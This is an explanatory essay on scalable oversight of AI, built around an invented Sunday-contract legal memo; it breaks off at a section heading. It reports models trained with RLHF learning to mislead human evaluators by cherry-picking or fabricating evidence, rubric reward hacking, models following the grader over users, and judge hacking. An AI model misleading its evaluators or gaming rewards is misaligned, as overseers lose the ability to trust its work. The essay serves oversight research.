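# Scalable Oversight of AI Answers That Are Argued, Not Looked Up

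## Scalable oversight and the weaker judge

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI work they could not reliably evaluate unaided. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the phrase for the problem of supervising a large quantity of machine output with limited human attention. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues shifted the emphasis from quantity to ability, writing of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Later work mostly follows them. The subject is still largely a research programme, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

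### Training by verdict

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score a response by comparing it with a known solution or running it against tests. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei pointed out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) that most useful tasks have no such automatic signal, so developers rely on judgment instead.

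In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate responses, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings so that it can score far more responses than people have time to read. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer variant that splits quality into a rubric of written criteria, has a language model score the response on each one, and combines the scores into a single number. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that fields such as creative writing and experimental design still depend on expert labels and AI ratings of this kind. A legal memo would too. Here, "judge" means whoever gives the verdict, a person or a weaker model, who need not know any law, and "court judge" means the official in a courtroom.

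The arrangement works as long as checking an answer is easier than producing it, which it usually is. It fails when the judge cannot tell good work from work that only looks good. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI, gives the example of a physicist hired to answer physics questions and paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson. This pay scheme rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

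Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive. In one of their tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had access to the story and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. After training, they approved the model's answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% under one reward and from 47% to 70% under another. The trained model cherry-picked or fabricated evidence, or used subtle causal fallacies to reach false conclusions. The model was small and the evaluators had little time, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems and careful readers,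 but any training that rewards a model for convincing its evaluators creates the same pressure to mislead them.

Putting an AI judge in the person's place does not remove the pressure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score for a response *y* as

J(y) = r(y) + B(y) + ε

where r is the real quality of the response, B is the joint effect of the judge's biases (towards long answers, say, or flattering ones, or ones that vouch for themselves) and ε is noise. Training pushes J upwards, and a rise in B serves that purpose as well as a rise in r. Noise tends to average out over many examples, while a bias keeps pushing the same way. When B climbs during training, the model is reward hacking.

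*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, as training went on, a model increasingly wrote that its response satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation the rubric asked for was missing. The AI judge could still give such responses high marks. The rubric score was 0.83, but it fell to 0.42 when a language model regraded the responses with a prompt that warned of such shortcuts. Because the lower score also came from a model, it is better evidence that the first judge was too generous than of how good the answers were.

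A model may go further and pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of made-up documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded a certain feature while the user or the developer wanted its opposite, and the other set reversed the two. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows what the grader rewards or what the user or developer wants. In one OpenAI training run without safety training, the model increasingly followed the grader as training progressed.

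A judge does more harm in training by wrongly approving an answer than by wrongly rejecting one, because a wrong approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. As Elasky and colleagues note, a wrong rejection only withholds reward from a good answer.

### The Sunday contract

In *No Right Answer?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) invented a dispute that shows what a judge of AI work can face. A legislature has passed a statute under which "sacrilegious contracts shall henceforth be invalid". Tom sues to enforce a contract that he and Tim signed on a Sunday, and Tim answers that signing it on a Sunday made it sacrilegious. The community is divided on this question, and very few legislators had considered it when they voted.

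Suppose Tom's lawyer asks an AI system for a memo, and the system concludes that the contract is valid. The memo and both earlier cases in it are invented.

| No. | Sentence of the memo | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The statute provides that "sacrilegious contracts shall henceforth be invalid". | Looked up, in the statute |
| 2 | Tom and Tim signed their contract on a Sunday. | Looked up, from the date on the contract and a calendar |
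| 3 | In *Ashdown v. Pryle* (invented), the court applied the statute to a contract to supply altar vessels for a mock mass, refused to enforce it, and wrote that "the offence lies in the thing promised". | Looked up, in the published judgment |
| 4 | In *Corrow v. Venn* (invented), the court enforced a lease signed on Good Friday, when the statute was already in force. | Looked up, in the published judgment |
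| 5 | These cases show that a contract is sacrilegious because of what the parties promise, whatever the day on which they sign. | Argued |
| 6 | Nothing about a Sunday calls for a different rule from Good Friday. | Argued |
| 7 | The contract between Tom and Tim is therefore valid. | Argued |

A looked-up claim can be settled by comparing it with a source or record that competent checkers read the same way. An argued claim is one whose correctness still depends on weighing reasons for and against it after everyone has read the sources. Anyone with a law library could check sentences 1 to 4 in an afternoon, and a second checker would get the same result.

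Sentence 5 is different because someone who has read both judgments in full still has to decide how broadly they apply. The court in *Ashdown* may have been thinking only about altar vessels and not have meant to set a general rule about days. The tenant in *Corrow* may never have raised the day of signing, in which case the court had no reason to rule on it. An overseer who checked only the first four sentences would have confirmed everything in the memo except sentence 5, which is the part Tom is paying for.

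### Ways of helping the judge

Most proposals for scalable oversight use AI systems to help the judge, but they differ in what the judge sees and what the systems are rewarded for.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of attack and reply rather than every consideration about either place, and relies on each system's incentive to choose its best argument.

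In the Sunday case, one system would defend the memo and the other would argue that the contract is invalid, perhaps by producing the page of *Corrow* where it appears that nobody mentioned Good Friday. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical question for any particular setting, though they also prove a theorem about an idealised judge. The claim can fail through judge hacking. As *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains, advanced systems may learn to exploit a human judge's prior beliefs and biases.

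Consultancy is debate without the opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a baseline for debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions and decides when to stop. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with deliberate dishonesty. Forcing the consultant to defend answers it would not endorse can make the baseline artificially weak, so Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy, in which the model chooses the answer it argues for.

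Consultancy also describes how most people interact with AI systems. Tom's lawyer, who reads the memo and asks follow-up questions of the system that wrote it, is in that position. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is often in that position too.

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's answer and reports them to the judge. An early one, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), worked mainly on summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), describes one built for computer code. It takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. For most of the training data, contractors inserted bugs into model-written code, recorded them, and then ranked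 critiques of the altered code. The inserted bug gave them something definite to look for. When they compared critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with one another less, and the resulting critics were worse.

It would be easy to plant a misquotation in sentence 3 of the memo, but it is harder to say what a planted fault in sentence 5 would look like if lawyers already disagree about that sentence. Critics can also invent faults, which is probably a worse problem in legal argument than in code, because almost any sentence in a legal argument is open to some objection. Elasky and colleagues combine critique with debate in a format they call proposer-critic debate. One system gives an answer and argues for it, the other may agree or disagree, and the judge rules on the answer.

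Decomposition into subquestions makes the judge's task smaller. In iterated amplification, the version by Christiano and colleagues, a person breaks a question that is too hard to answer alone into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, slightly harder round. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems with a hand-written algorithm in the person's role, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

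Parts of the Sunday contract question break down well into subquestions, such as what the court in *Ashdown* ordered and whether the tenant in *Corrow* raised the day of signing. Even with good answers to these, someone must still decide what they add up to. Christiano and colleagues say the standard for a good answer is implicit in how that person combines the subanswers, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts.

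### The need for an answer key

To find out whether any of these methods helps, researchers have to know when the judge got it right. Bowman and colleagues developed an experimental design called sandwiching, which they took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. The aim is to find a technique that people can eventually trust without the experts. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues left out the experts and used multiple-choice questions with an answer key, a list of correct answers against which an experiment scores its judges.

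The need for an answer key has shaped which questions the field studies. Barnes and colleagues wanted physics problems with clearly one right answer. For several promising problems, they found a fairly reasonable case for the dishonest side while constructing its argument, and they hoped to fix these problems by changing the set-up. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles so that they could audit every verdict, and they leave it as a hypothesis that their findings extend to fuzzier work. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has sketched how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The team leaves out questions that involve value judgments and assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough.

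These are all sensible choices for measurement, but together they exclude questions like Tom and Tim's, where each side has a reasonable case and changing the set-up would mean changing the law.

### Why law

Law has most of what a test of oversight needs, except an undisputed answer key. Its sources are written, so the looked-up part of an answer can be separated from the rest. It also has many trained experts, and its officials have to reach decisions. In Dworkin's account of how lawyers ordinarily talk, either Tom's contract is valid and the court judge has at least a prima facie duty to enforce it, or it is not valid and the duty is to refuse. Legal philosophers have argued at length over whether such questions have right answers, which an overseer would want to know before trying to reward them.

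AI-written legal work already shows the need for scalable oversight. *LegalScope* (2026) tested models on real cases as well as exam questions, and found fluent answers that cited plausible rules but whose conclusions rested on an over-broad rule, a missing condition or facts that nobody had supplied. Two practising Chinese lawyers scored 280 of the real-case answers. They agreed more on whether the citations were relevant (a weighted kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) than on whether the argument was valid (0.56). This gap is only suggestive, because the answers came from just ten prompts and relevance is itself partly a matter of judgment.

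Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that jurisprudence and alignment share a structure, which makes law more than a convenient test. Jurisprudence studies how court judges should decide cases, and alignment studies how to make AI models conform to human values. On Caputo's account, court judges extrapolate from precedent and models from training data, and both meet new cases that the past would support deciding in more than one way. A court judge must then rely on justice, policy or principle, and a model on the values its developers have trained into it. Caputo pairs Dworkin's theory, in which general moral principles guide the choice among readings of past decisions, with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on AI feedback based on written principles. Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy is paired with methods that align models through collections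 of example cases. Caputo also points to a weakness in having one AI system oversee another, since there are then two models to align and people reach one of them only through the other. The analogy compares the model to a court judge. Whoever checks Tom's memo is more like a reader who must say whether a judgment is correct, and the shared structure does not by itself establish what would make it correct.

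## What checking a citation establishes

Much of the work of checking an AI-written legal memo is checking its citations. A single citation raises several questions, which get harder in roughly the order a careful reader would ask them. Here is how the check might go for *Ashdown v. Pryle*, the invented case about altar vessels in Tom's memo.

| Question | What the checker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
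| Does the source exist? | Looks for the case in a library or database | Yes |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Searches the judgment for "the offence lies in the thing promised" | Yes |
| Is it still in force? | Looks for later decisions that overruled or reversed it | Yes, there are none |
| Does it support the sentence that cites it? | Compares the judgment with the sentence | Yes for sentence 3, disputed for sentence 5 |
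| How much weight does it carry here? | Considers the court's rank, the reasons for the remark and how similar the facts are | Disputed |

Two checkers would agree about the existence, wording and later history of *Ashdown*. They would also agree that it supports sentence 3, which only reports what the court did and wrote. But they could disagree about whether it supports the general rule in sentence 5, and looking up the case would not settle that.

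The rest of the memo divides in the same way. The citation to the statute passes if the statute contains the quoted words and they have not been repealed. The memo quotes nothing from *Corrow v. Venn*, so the checker confirms the lease, its date and the order enforcing it. The checker can also easily look up the rank of the court that decided *Corrow*, which matters because a higher court need not follow a lower one. But looking things up can't settle how much the case should count if nobody in it mentioned Good Friday, so that has to be argued.

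### Why the early questions are easy to oversee

Checking that a case exists, or that it contains certain words, is easy to oversee. The checker compares one sentence with one document and can ignore the rest of the memo. This takes little legal training and anyone would get the same result, so software can do much of it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it can't find. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) presents a benchmark for detecting fabricated legal material, in which the checker first confirms that the case exists. If there is no such case, or the name does not match the reference, the checker treats every quotation and holding under that citation as fabricated too.

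These advantages shrink as the questions get harder, sometimes surprisingly early. Even a search for quoted words requires a decision about what counts as a quotation. *GRACE* (2026), which built a set of questions and answers on Canadian law, found that a model often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between. A plain text search would have flagged these legally valid quotations as fabrications. *GRACE* therefore accepted a quotation if every fragment appeared word for word in the act. A computer can apply that rule consistently, but the rule can't distinguish a harmless omission from one that removes an exception.

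Comparing a sentence with the document it cites does not establish that the source is still in force. If a later court had overruled *Ashdown*, the quotation in sentence 3 would still be accurate, and nothing in the judgment would show that it had been overruled. Lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case, but a citator can miss the problem too. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer about abortion law from the research tool Lexis+ AI. The answer used a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which was real, had not been overturned, and carried a positive citator symbol, but the tool had relied on a passage in *Reynolds* describing *Casey*. A checker who followed the link and looked at the symbol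 would have approved the answer.

A warning symbol can also be hard to interpret. On the research service Westlaw, a red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one of its points, and someone still has to check whether the memo relies on that point.

Legal training matters when a checker has to distinguish what a court decided from what else appears in its judgment. According to Westlaw's AI tool, the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they made in an online game. Magesh and colleagues explain that the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. Because very similar words appear in the judgment, a text search would still seem to confirm the tool's answer.

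A checker also cannot always ignore the rest of the memo. Sentence 4 accurately reports *Corrow*, whatever the other sentences say, but whether *Corrow* supports sentence 5 depends on how broad sentence 5 is. *Corrow* would be good authority for the claim that signing a lease on Good Friday does not automatically make it invalid, but "whatever the day" goes well beyond what the court decided. The value of *Corrow* also depends on how one reads *Ashdown*. *Corrow* looks like an application of *Ashdown* if that case laid down a general rule about the thing promised, but it has to support the rule alone if *Ashdown* was only about altar vessels.

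### Fabricated and misgrounded citations

Magesh and colleagues centered their study on the difference between a source that exists and one that supports the answer. In spring 2024 they put 202 queries to three commercial research tools and, for comparison, to GPT-4. The queries ranged from bar exam questions to recent changes in the law. The researchers registered them in advance so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The commercial tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model then writes an answer from the results.

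The researchers marked an answer as false if it contained an inaccurate statement, and as misgrounded if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. Their example of a misgrounded answer is the claim that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The claim is true and the case exists, so only someone who knows or reads *Miranda* would spot the fault. The researchers counted both kinds of answer as hallucinations, which the commercial tools produced for 17% to 33% of queries.

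One vendor advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that was defensible only in that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every query.

The percentages are out of date because they describe products from early 2024, but the study is still useful evidence about citation checking. A fourth labeller, who had only the written criteria, relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time (kappa 0.77). So people can judge fairly consistently whether a source supports an answer, at least for research queries, many of which had known answers.

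Outright fabrication seems to be declining. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated material, typically fake citations. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, with more than five weeks of that quarter left. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline. However, the database includes only errors that somebody noticed, and a nonexistent case is the easiest error to notice.

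Other errors are attracting more attention. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court that said in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. In a Delaware case described in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a lawyer turned one into the other by removing the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief while leaving the false legal propositions in place. After that edit, a search for quoted words would have found nothing wrong. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) notes that one US state now requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". On a narrow reading, a brief could meet that requirement while citing a real case for something the court never decided.

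Software is much worse at checking whether a citation supports a claim than at noticing that it is to the wrong case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and either replaced the cited case or changed only the page number. The fourteen model configurations tested caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. When they missed a wrong page, they had accepted the citation because the case was on the right topic. Prompting them to check the cited page caught more errors but also produced more false alarms.

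People in a hurry also accept citations that don't support the claim. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes real court cases that pass a citator search and look relevant on a quick skim but don't support the point at issue.

Verma had an answer key because the experiment introduced each fault deliberately, much as contractors planted bugs to train OpenAI's code critic. That method is hard to apply to sentence 5, which relies on the right pages of the right cases.

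### Faithful to the wrong source

Developers of retrieval systems often measure support automatically with a faithfulness score. A language model splits a report into separate claims and judges whether the retrieved text supports each one:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The score doesn't measure whether the system retrieved the right text. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) describes a prototype built to help Dutch environmental inspectors screen incidents at two Tata Steel coke plants. For each of 74 incidents, the system retrieved permit conditions and GPT-5.1 wrote a report citing them. Some conditions applied to only one of the plants, but the wording for the two plants overlapped, so the search often returned conditions for the wrong plant.

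With one search method, 58.1% of the reports cited a permit condition that applied only to the other plant, yet the factual faithfulness score was 0.82. Jurkevicius and Hsu then labelled each condition by plant and moved the wrong plant's conditions to the bottom of the search results. After that, no reports cited the wrong plant's conditions, but factual faithfulness rose only to 0.83. A second score, which compared only the legal parts of each report with only the permit conditions, rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but readers could not tell from it that the earlier reports had used the wrong plant's conditions. An AI judge explicitly instructed to check whether each condition applied to the right chimney was better at detecting this error. Its average mark for legal grounding rose from 2.47 to 2.98 out of 3.

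This was a looked-up error that anyone could have found by comparing the plant named in the report with the one named in the condition. The faithfulness score missed it because it doesn't measure whether the source applies. A memo for Tom based entirely on a neighbouring country's sacrilege statute could also score very well.

Jurkevicius and Hsu add that zero wrong-plant reports means only that the filter worked, not that the system chose the right conditions. Their pollution readings came from the surrounding air, but the permits regulate emissions at the source, so even a report citing the right condition could not establish from those readings that the plant had broken it.

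### A Polish exam for appeal-board members

An exam that marks legal knowledge and legal reasoning separately gives some idea of how much performance on the two can differ. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The first part has 50 multiple-choice questions. The second gives candidates the facts of a dispute and asks for a full written judgment. The models could search statutes, commentary and earlier decisions, and the official exam jury marked their work.

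GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the multiple-choice test and Bielik, a small Polish model, scored 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet hit usage limits and submitted only 30 answers, 20 of them correct. The pass mark for the written judgment was 50 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. All three scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions.

Karp and colleagues summarise this as 72% factual correctness and less than 40% accuracy in legal reasoning. They do not show the calculation, but 72% is the average for the two models that finished the test. The legal reasoning figure fits the jury's marks for substance, which were 30, 23 and 5 out of 90. GPT-4.1 did much better at extracting dates, fees and other formal details, with about 98% accuracy on a separate set of 101 cases.

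The contrast between looking up and arguing is less clean than it appears from these numbers. Some of the written work cited articles that do not exist, which a lookup would have caught. There was also only one written case, and the jury knew that the candidates were AI systems. Even so, the jury commented mostly on reasoning. The jury found that GPT-4.1, in a judgment that looked professional at first glance, had invented a legal problem that the facts did not raise.

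The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the same judgments. It awarded them 88, 90 and 85 out of 100, even though it had received marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. For legal provisions, where the jury had given zero, it gave each judgment 28 out of 30. An overseer relying on GPT-4o's marks would have passed all three candidates.

These models date from the first half of 2025. For newer ones, Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*, reports results that the legal AI company Harvey published from more than 1,200 tasks modelled on law-firm work. In May 2026, leading models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks under an all-or-nothing standard. This figure may make the models look worse than they are, because the benchmark has about 75,000 marking criteria, or roughly 60 per task. A model that met each criterion 96% of the time would complete only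 about 9% of tasks if its errors were independent. Harvey's later research on AI-written briefs, which Hicks describes, is more telling because it found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks notes that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch such errors.

### From sound citations to a right conclusion

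Even if every citation in Tom's memo is accurate, that does not establish that the contract is valid. Tim's lawyer could ask another AI system for a memo that repeats sentences 1 to 4 word for word, followed by a narrow reading of *Ashdown* and *Corrow*, the claim that doing business on a holy day is a familiar example of sacrilege, and the conclusion that the contract is invalid. Both memos would pass the same citation check, even though their conclusions contradict each other.

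A failed citation check also doesn't prove a conclusion wrong. It removes one support, and there may be others. For example, the Constitution protects same-sex marriage even if someone wrongly cites *Miranda* for it.

Omissions are harder still to catch, since a citation check covers only the sources a memo cites. If another court had refused to enforce a contract because the parties signed it on a Sunday, Tom's memo could leave that case out and still pass the check. Legal arguments are defeasible, meaning that a further consideration can defeat them even when everything they cite is accurate. A checker would have to search for reasons the contract might be invalid, then decide whether they outweigh the reasons in the memo.

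## What evaluating an argument requires

Someone evaluating Tom's memo should test whether its sentences support its conclusion before searching for missing reasons and weighing them. This test shows that the memo omits what Tom and Tim promised each other. If sentence 5 is right and only the thing promised matters, the case depends on that missing fact. A contract to supply vessels for another mock mass, for example, would be invalid whatever day they signed it. Anyone could fill this gap by reading the contract, but checking the sentences one at a time would not reveal it, because no single sentence contains the mistake.

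### Deductive and defeasible arguments

In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. For example, if all humans are living beings and all living beings are mortal, then all humans are mortal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes such arguments as typically monotonic, which means that if A and B imply C, then A, B and D also imply C, whatever D is. Someone who has confirmed the premises of a mathematical proof and every step in it can therefore stop checking. A later discovery might show that a premise was false, but the conclusion would still follow from the premises.

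In a defeasible argument, new information can break the link between a reason and its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such reasoning "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives a simple example from perception. Someone believes with good reason that a wall is grey because it looks grey. If they then learn that the lighting is tinted, the wall still looks grey, but they no longer have much reason to think that it is.

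*Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) describes legal interpretation as building a persuasive argument from accepted sources of law, and contrasts this with deduction. Sentence 6 of the memo, for example, is an argument by analogy: a lease signed on Good Friday was enforceable, so a contract signed on a Sunday should be too. Disputes over an analogy are usually about whether the two cases are alike in the way that matters. Tim's lawyer might point out that one of the Ten Commandments concerns the sabbath and none concerns Good Friday. That would weaken sentence 6, even though everything the memo reports about *Corrow* would still be accurate.

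Tom's lawyer could try to avoid this by rewriting the memo as a deduction. The memo would then argue that a contract is sacrilegious only if the parties promise something sacrilegious, that Tom and Tim promised nothing sacrilegious, and that their contract is therefore not sacrilegious. This argument is valid, but its first premise restates sentence 5, which still rests on two cases that a court might read more narrowly, so the uncertainty is now in a premise but is no smaller.

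The two kinds of argument also differ in what an evaluator can establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on argument, the philosopher Gerald Massey held that one can show a deductive argument is valid by exhibiting its valid form, but that failing to find such a form never proves it invalid, since someone may later find a better translation into logic. Defeasible arguments are closer to the reverse, because one good objection can show that the argument fails as it stands, but nobody can show that no further objections exist.

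### Toulmin's parts of an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a way of taking such arguments apart in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), a book that van Eemeren and Verheij, in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective*, count among the beginnings of modern argumentation theory. Tom's memo divides up like this:

| Part | What it does | In the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The contract is valid (sentence 7) |
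| Data | Give the facts of the case | Tom and Tim signed on a Sunday (sentence 2); what they promised is missing |
| Warrant | Justifies the step from data to claim | A contract is sacrilegious because of what the parties promise, whatever the day (sentence 5) |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | The statute, *Ashdown* and *Corrow* (sentences 1, 3 and 4) |
| Rebuttal | Names conditions under which the step fails | None, though sentence 6 answers one in advance |

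Toulmin also allowed for a qualifier, a word such as "presumably" that shows how strongly the data support the claim. The memo states its conclusion without one.

People can look up the data and the wording of the backing, but they can't look up the warrant and have to argue about whether the backing is good enough to support it. What counts as good backing also varies between subjects. *Bingo! Promising Developments In Argumentation Theory* (2014) explains that Toulmin thought anyone studying reasonable argument had to look at how people argue in each field. In common-law systems, for instance, lawyers distinguish the *ratio decidendi* of a judgment, the rule that later courts have to follow, from *obiter dicta*, which are incidental remarks. Linna and Linna note that courts don't label which is which. If "the offence lies in the thing promised" was an incidental remark, then sentence 5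 has much weaker backing than it appears to, even though the quotation is exact.

The empty rebuttal row is the hardest for an evaluator to interpret. The memo may contain no rebuttals because none exist, because its author didn't look for any, or because its author found one and left it out.

### Dung's theory of attack and defence

Toulmin's model describes one argument at a time. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung worked out how an argument's standing depends on the other arguments around it. He set out to give a precise account of the old saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best", and he begins with two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise the first's government. The second replies that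 the first's government does the same. Neither is ahead until the first adds that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has won.

The theory ignores what is inside an argument. An *argumentation framework* is just a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. Dung then defines several properties of a set S of arguments:

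- S is *conflict-free* if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- An argument is *acceptable* with respect to S if S attacks everything that attacks the argument. In other words, S defends it.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members.
- S is a *preferred extension* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.
- The *grounded extension* is what a cautious reader would accept. With finitely many arguments, one can find it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding any that these defend, and repeating this until there is nothing left to add.

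A preferred extension is a position that someone could consistently hold and defend. There may be several, and they may contradict each other. There is always exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty.

In the Sunday case, let A be the argument that the contract is valid and B the argument that it is invalid. Each attacks the other. Neither is free from attack, so the grounded extension is empty and a cautious reader accepts neither. But {A} and {B} are each admissible, because each argument attacks its only attacker. These are the two preferred extensions.

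Tom's lawyer searches the legislative record and finds a preamble to the original bill explaining that "sacrilegious" refers to a contract's purpose. This is argument C, which attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the grounded extension starts with C. C defends A by attacking B, A's only attacker, so A joins the set. The grounded extension is {A, C}, which is also the only preferred extension, so the contract appears to be valid.

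Then Tim's lawyer finds argument D, which attacks C. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, and a committee report explains the amended version without mentioning what "sacrilegious" refers to. This matters because, according to Linna and Linna, the reasoning in the committee report supersedes the original preamble if parliament changed the bill. Nothing attacks D, so it goes into the grounded extension. But D attacks neither A nor B, so it does not defend either against the other, and the grounded extension is only {D}. There are again two preferred extensions, one with A and one with B.

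| Arguments | Attacks | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A and B attack each other | Empty | {A} and {B} |
| A, B, C | The same, and C attacks B | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| A, B, C, D | The same, and D attacks C | {D} | {A, D} and {B, D} |

D is not about whether Sunday contracts are sacrilegious, and the wording of A, B and C has not changed. Someone who had understood those three arguments perfectly would have accepted A, and could not have discovered D by rereading them. Evaluating an argument therefore depends on other arguments, including some in which its conclusion never appears.

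Further replies can change the result again. If the amendment concerned a different clause, that would be an argument E against D, and it would restore both C and A. An evaluator who stops after C or E accepts the memo, while one who stops after D is undecided. It therefore matters a lot whether the exchange ended because nobody had a further reply or because time ran out.

Dung's framework takes attacks between arguments as given, so the evaluator has to decide which attacks are real. The evaluator also has to weigh the arguments. With D included, A and B block each other, even if one of them is far stronger. A scholar could leave the conflict unresolved, but Linna and Linna point out that a judge has to give judgment and can't answer that the law is unclear. Researchers have extended the framework with rankings of arguments and with standards of proof, but someone still has to supply the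 ranking. Lawyers take part of their ranking from precedent, since past decisions show which reasons prevailed over which.

### How much an empty search is worth

A failed search for anything like D is evidence that nothing like it exists, even though an evaluator can't prove that. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg similarly argued that we can know no meteor hit a major city yesterday, because we would have heard by now. This inference is good only because many people watch for such events and would report them.

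The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a serious objection if one existed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the memo omits a serious objection. If a search that would find such an objection half the time turns up nothing, the chance falls to about 18%. If the search would have found it nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 4%. Rereading the memo more carefully is not a search of this kind and shouldn't change the estimate much.

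This is one reason to have a second AI system argue for Tim. If it is capable and motivated and still can't find anything like D, the judge has some evidence that nothing like D exists. But it is hard to know how often the system finds such objections when they do exist. Experimenters could estimate this by withholding an objection they already know about and counting how often the system finds it. However, known objections are probably easier to find than ones nobody has thought of, so the estimate would tend to be too high.

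### A novice and two experts

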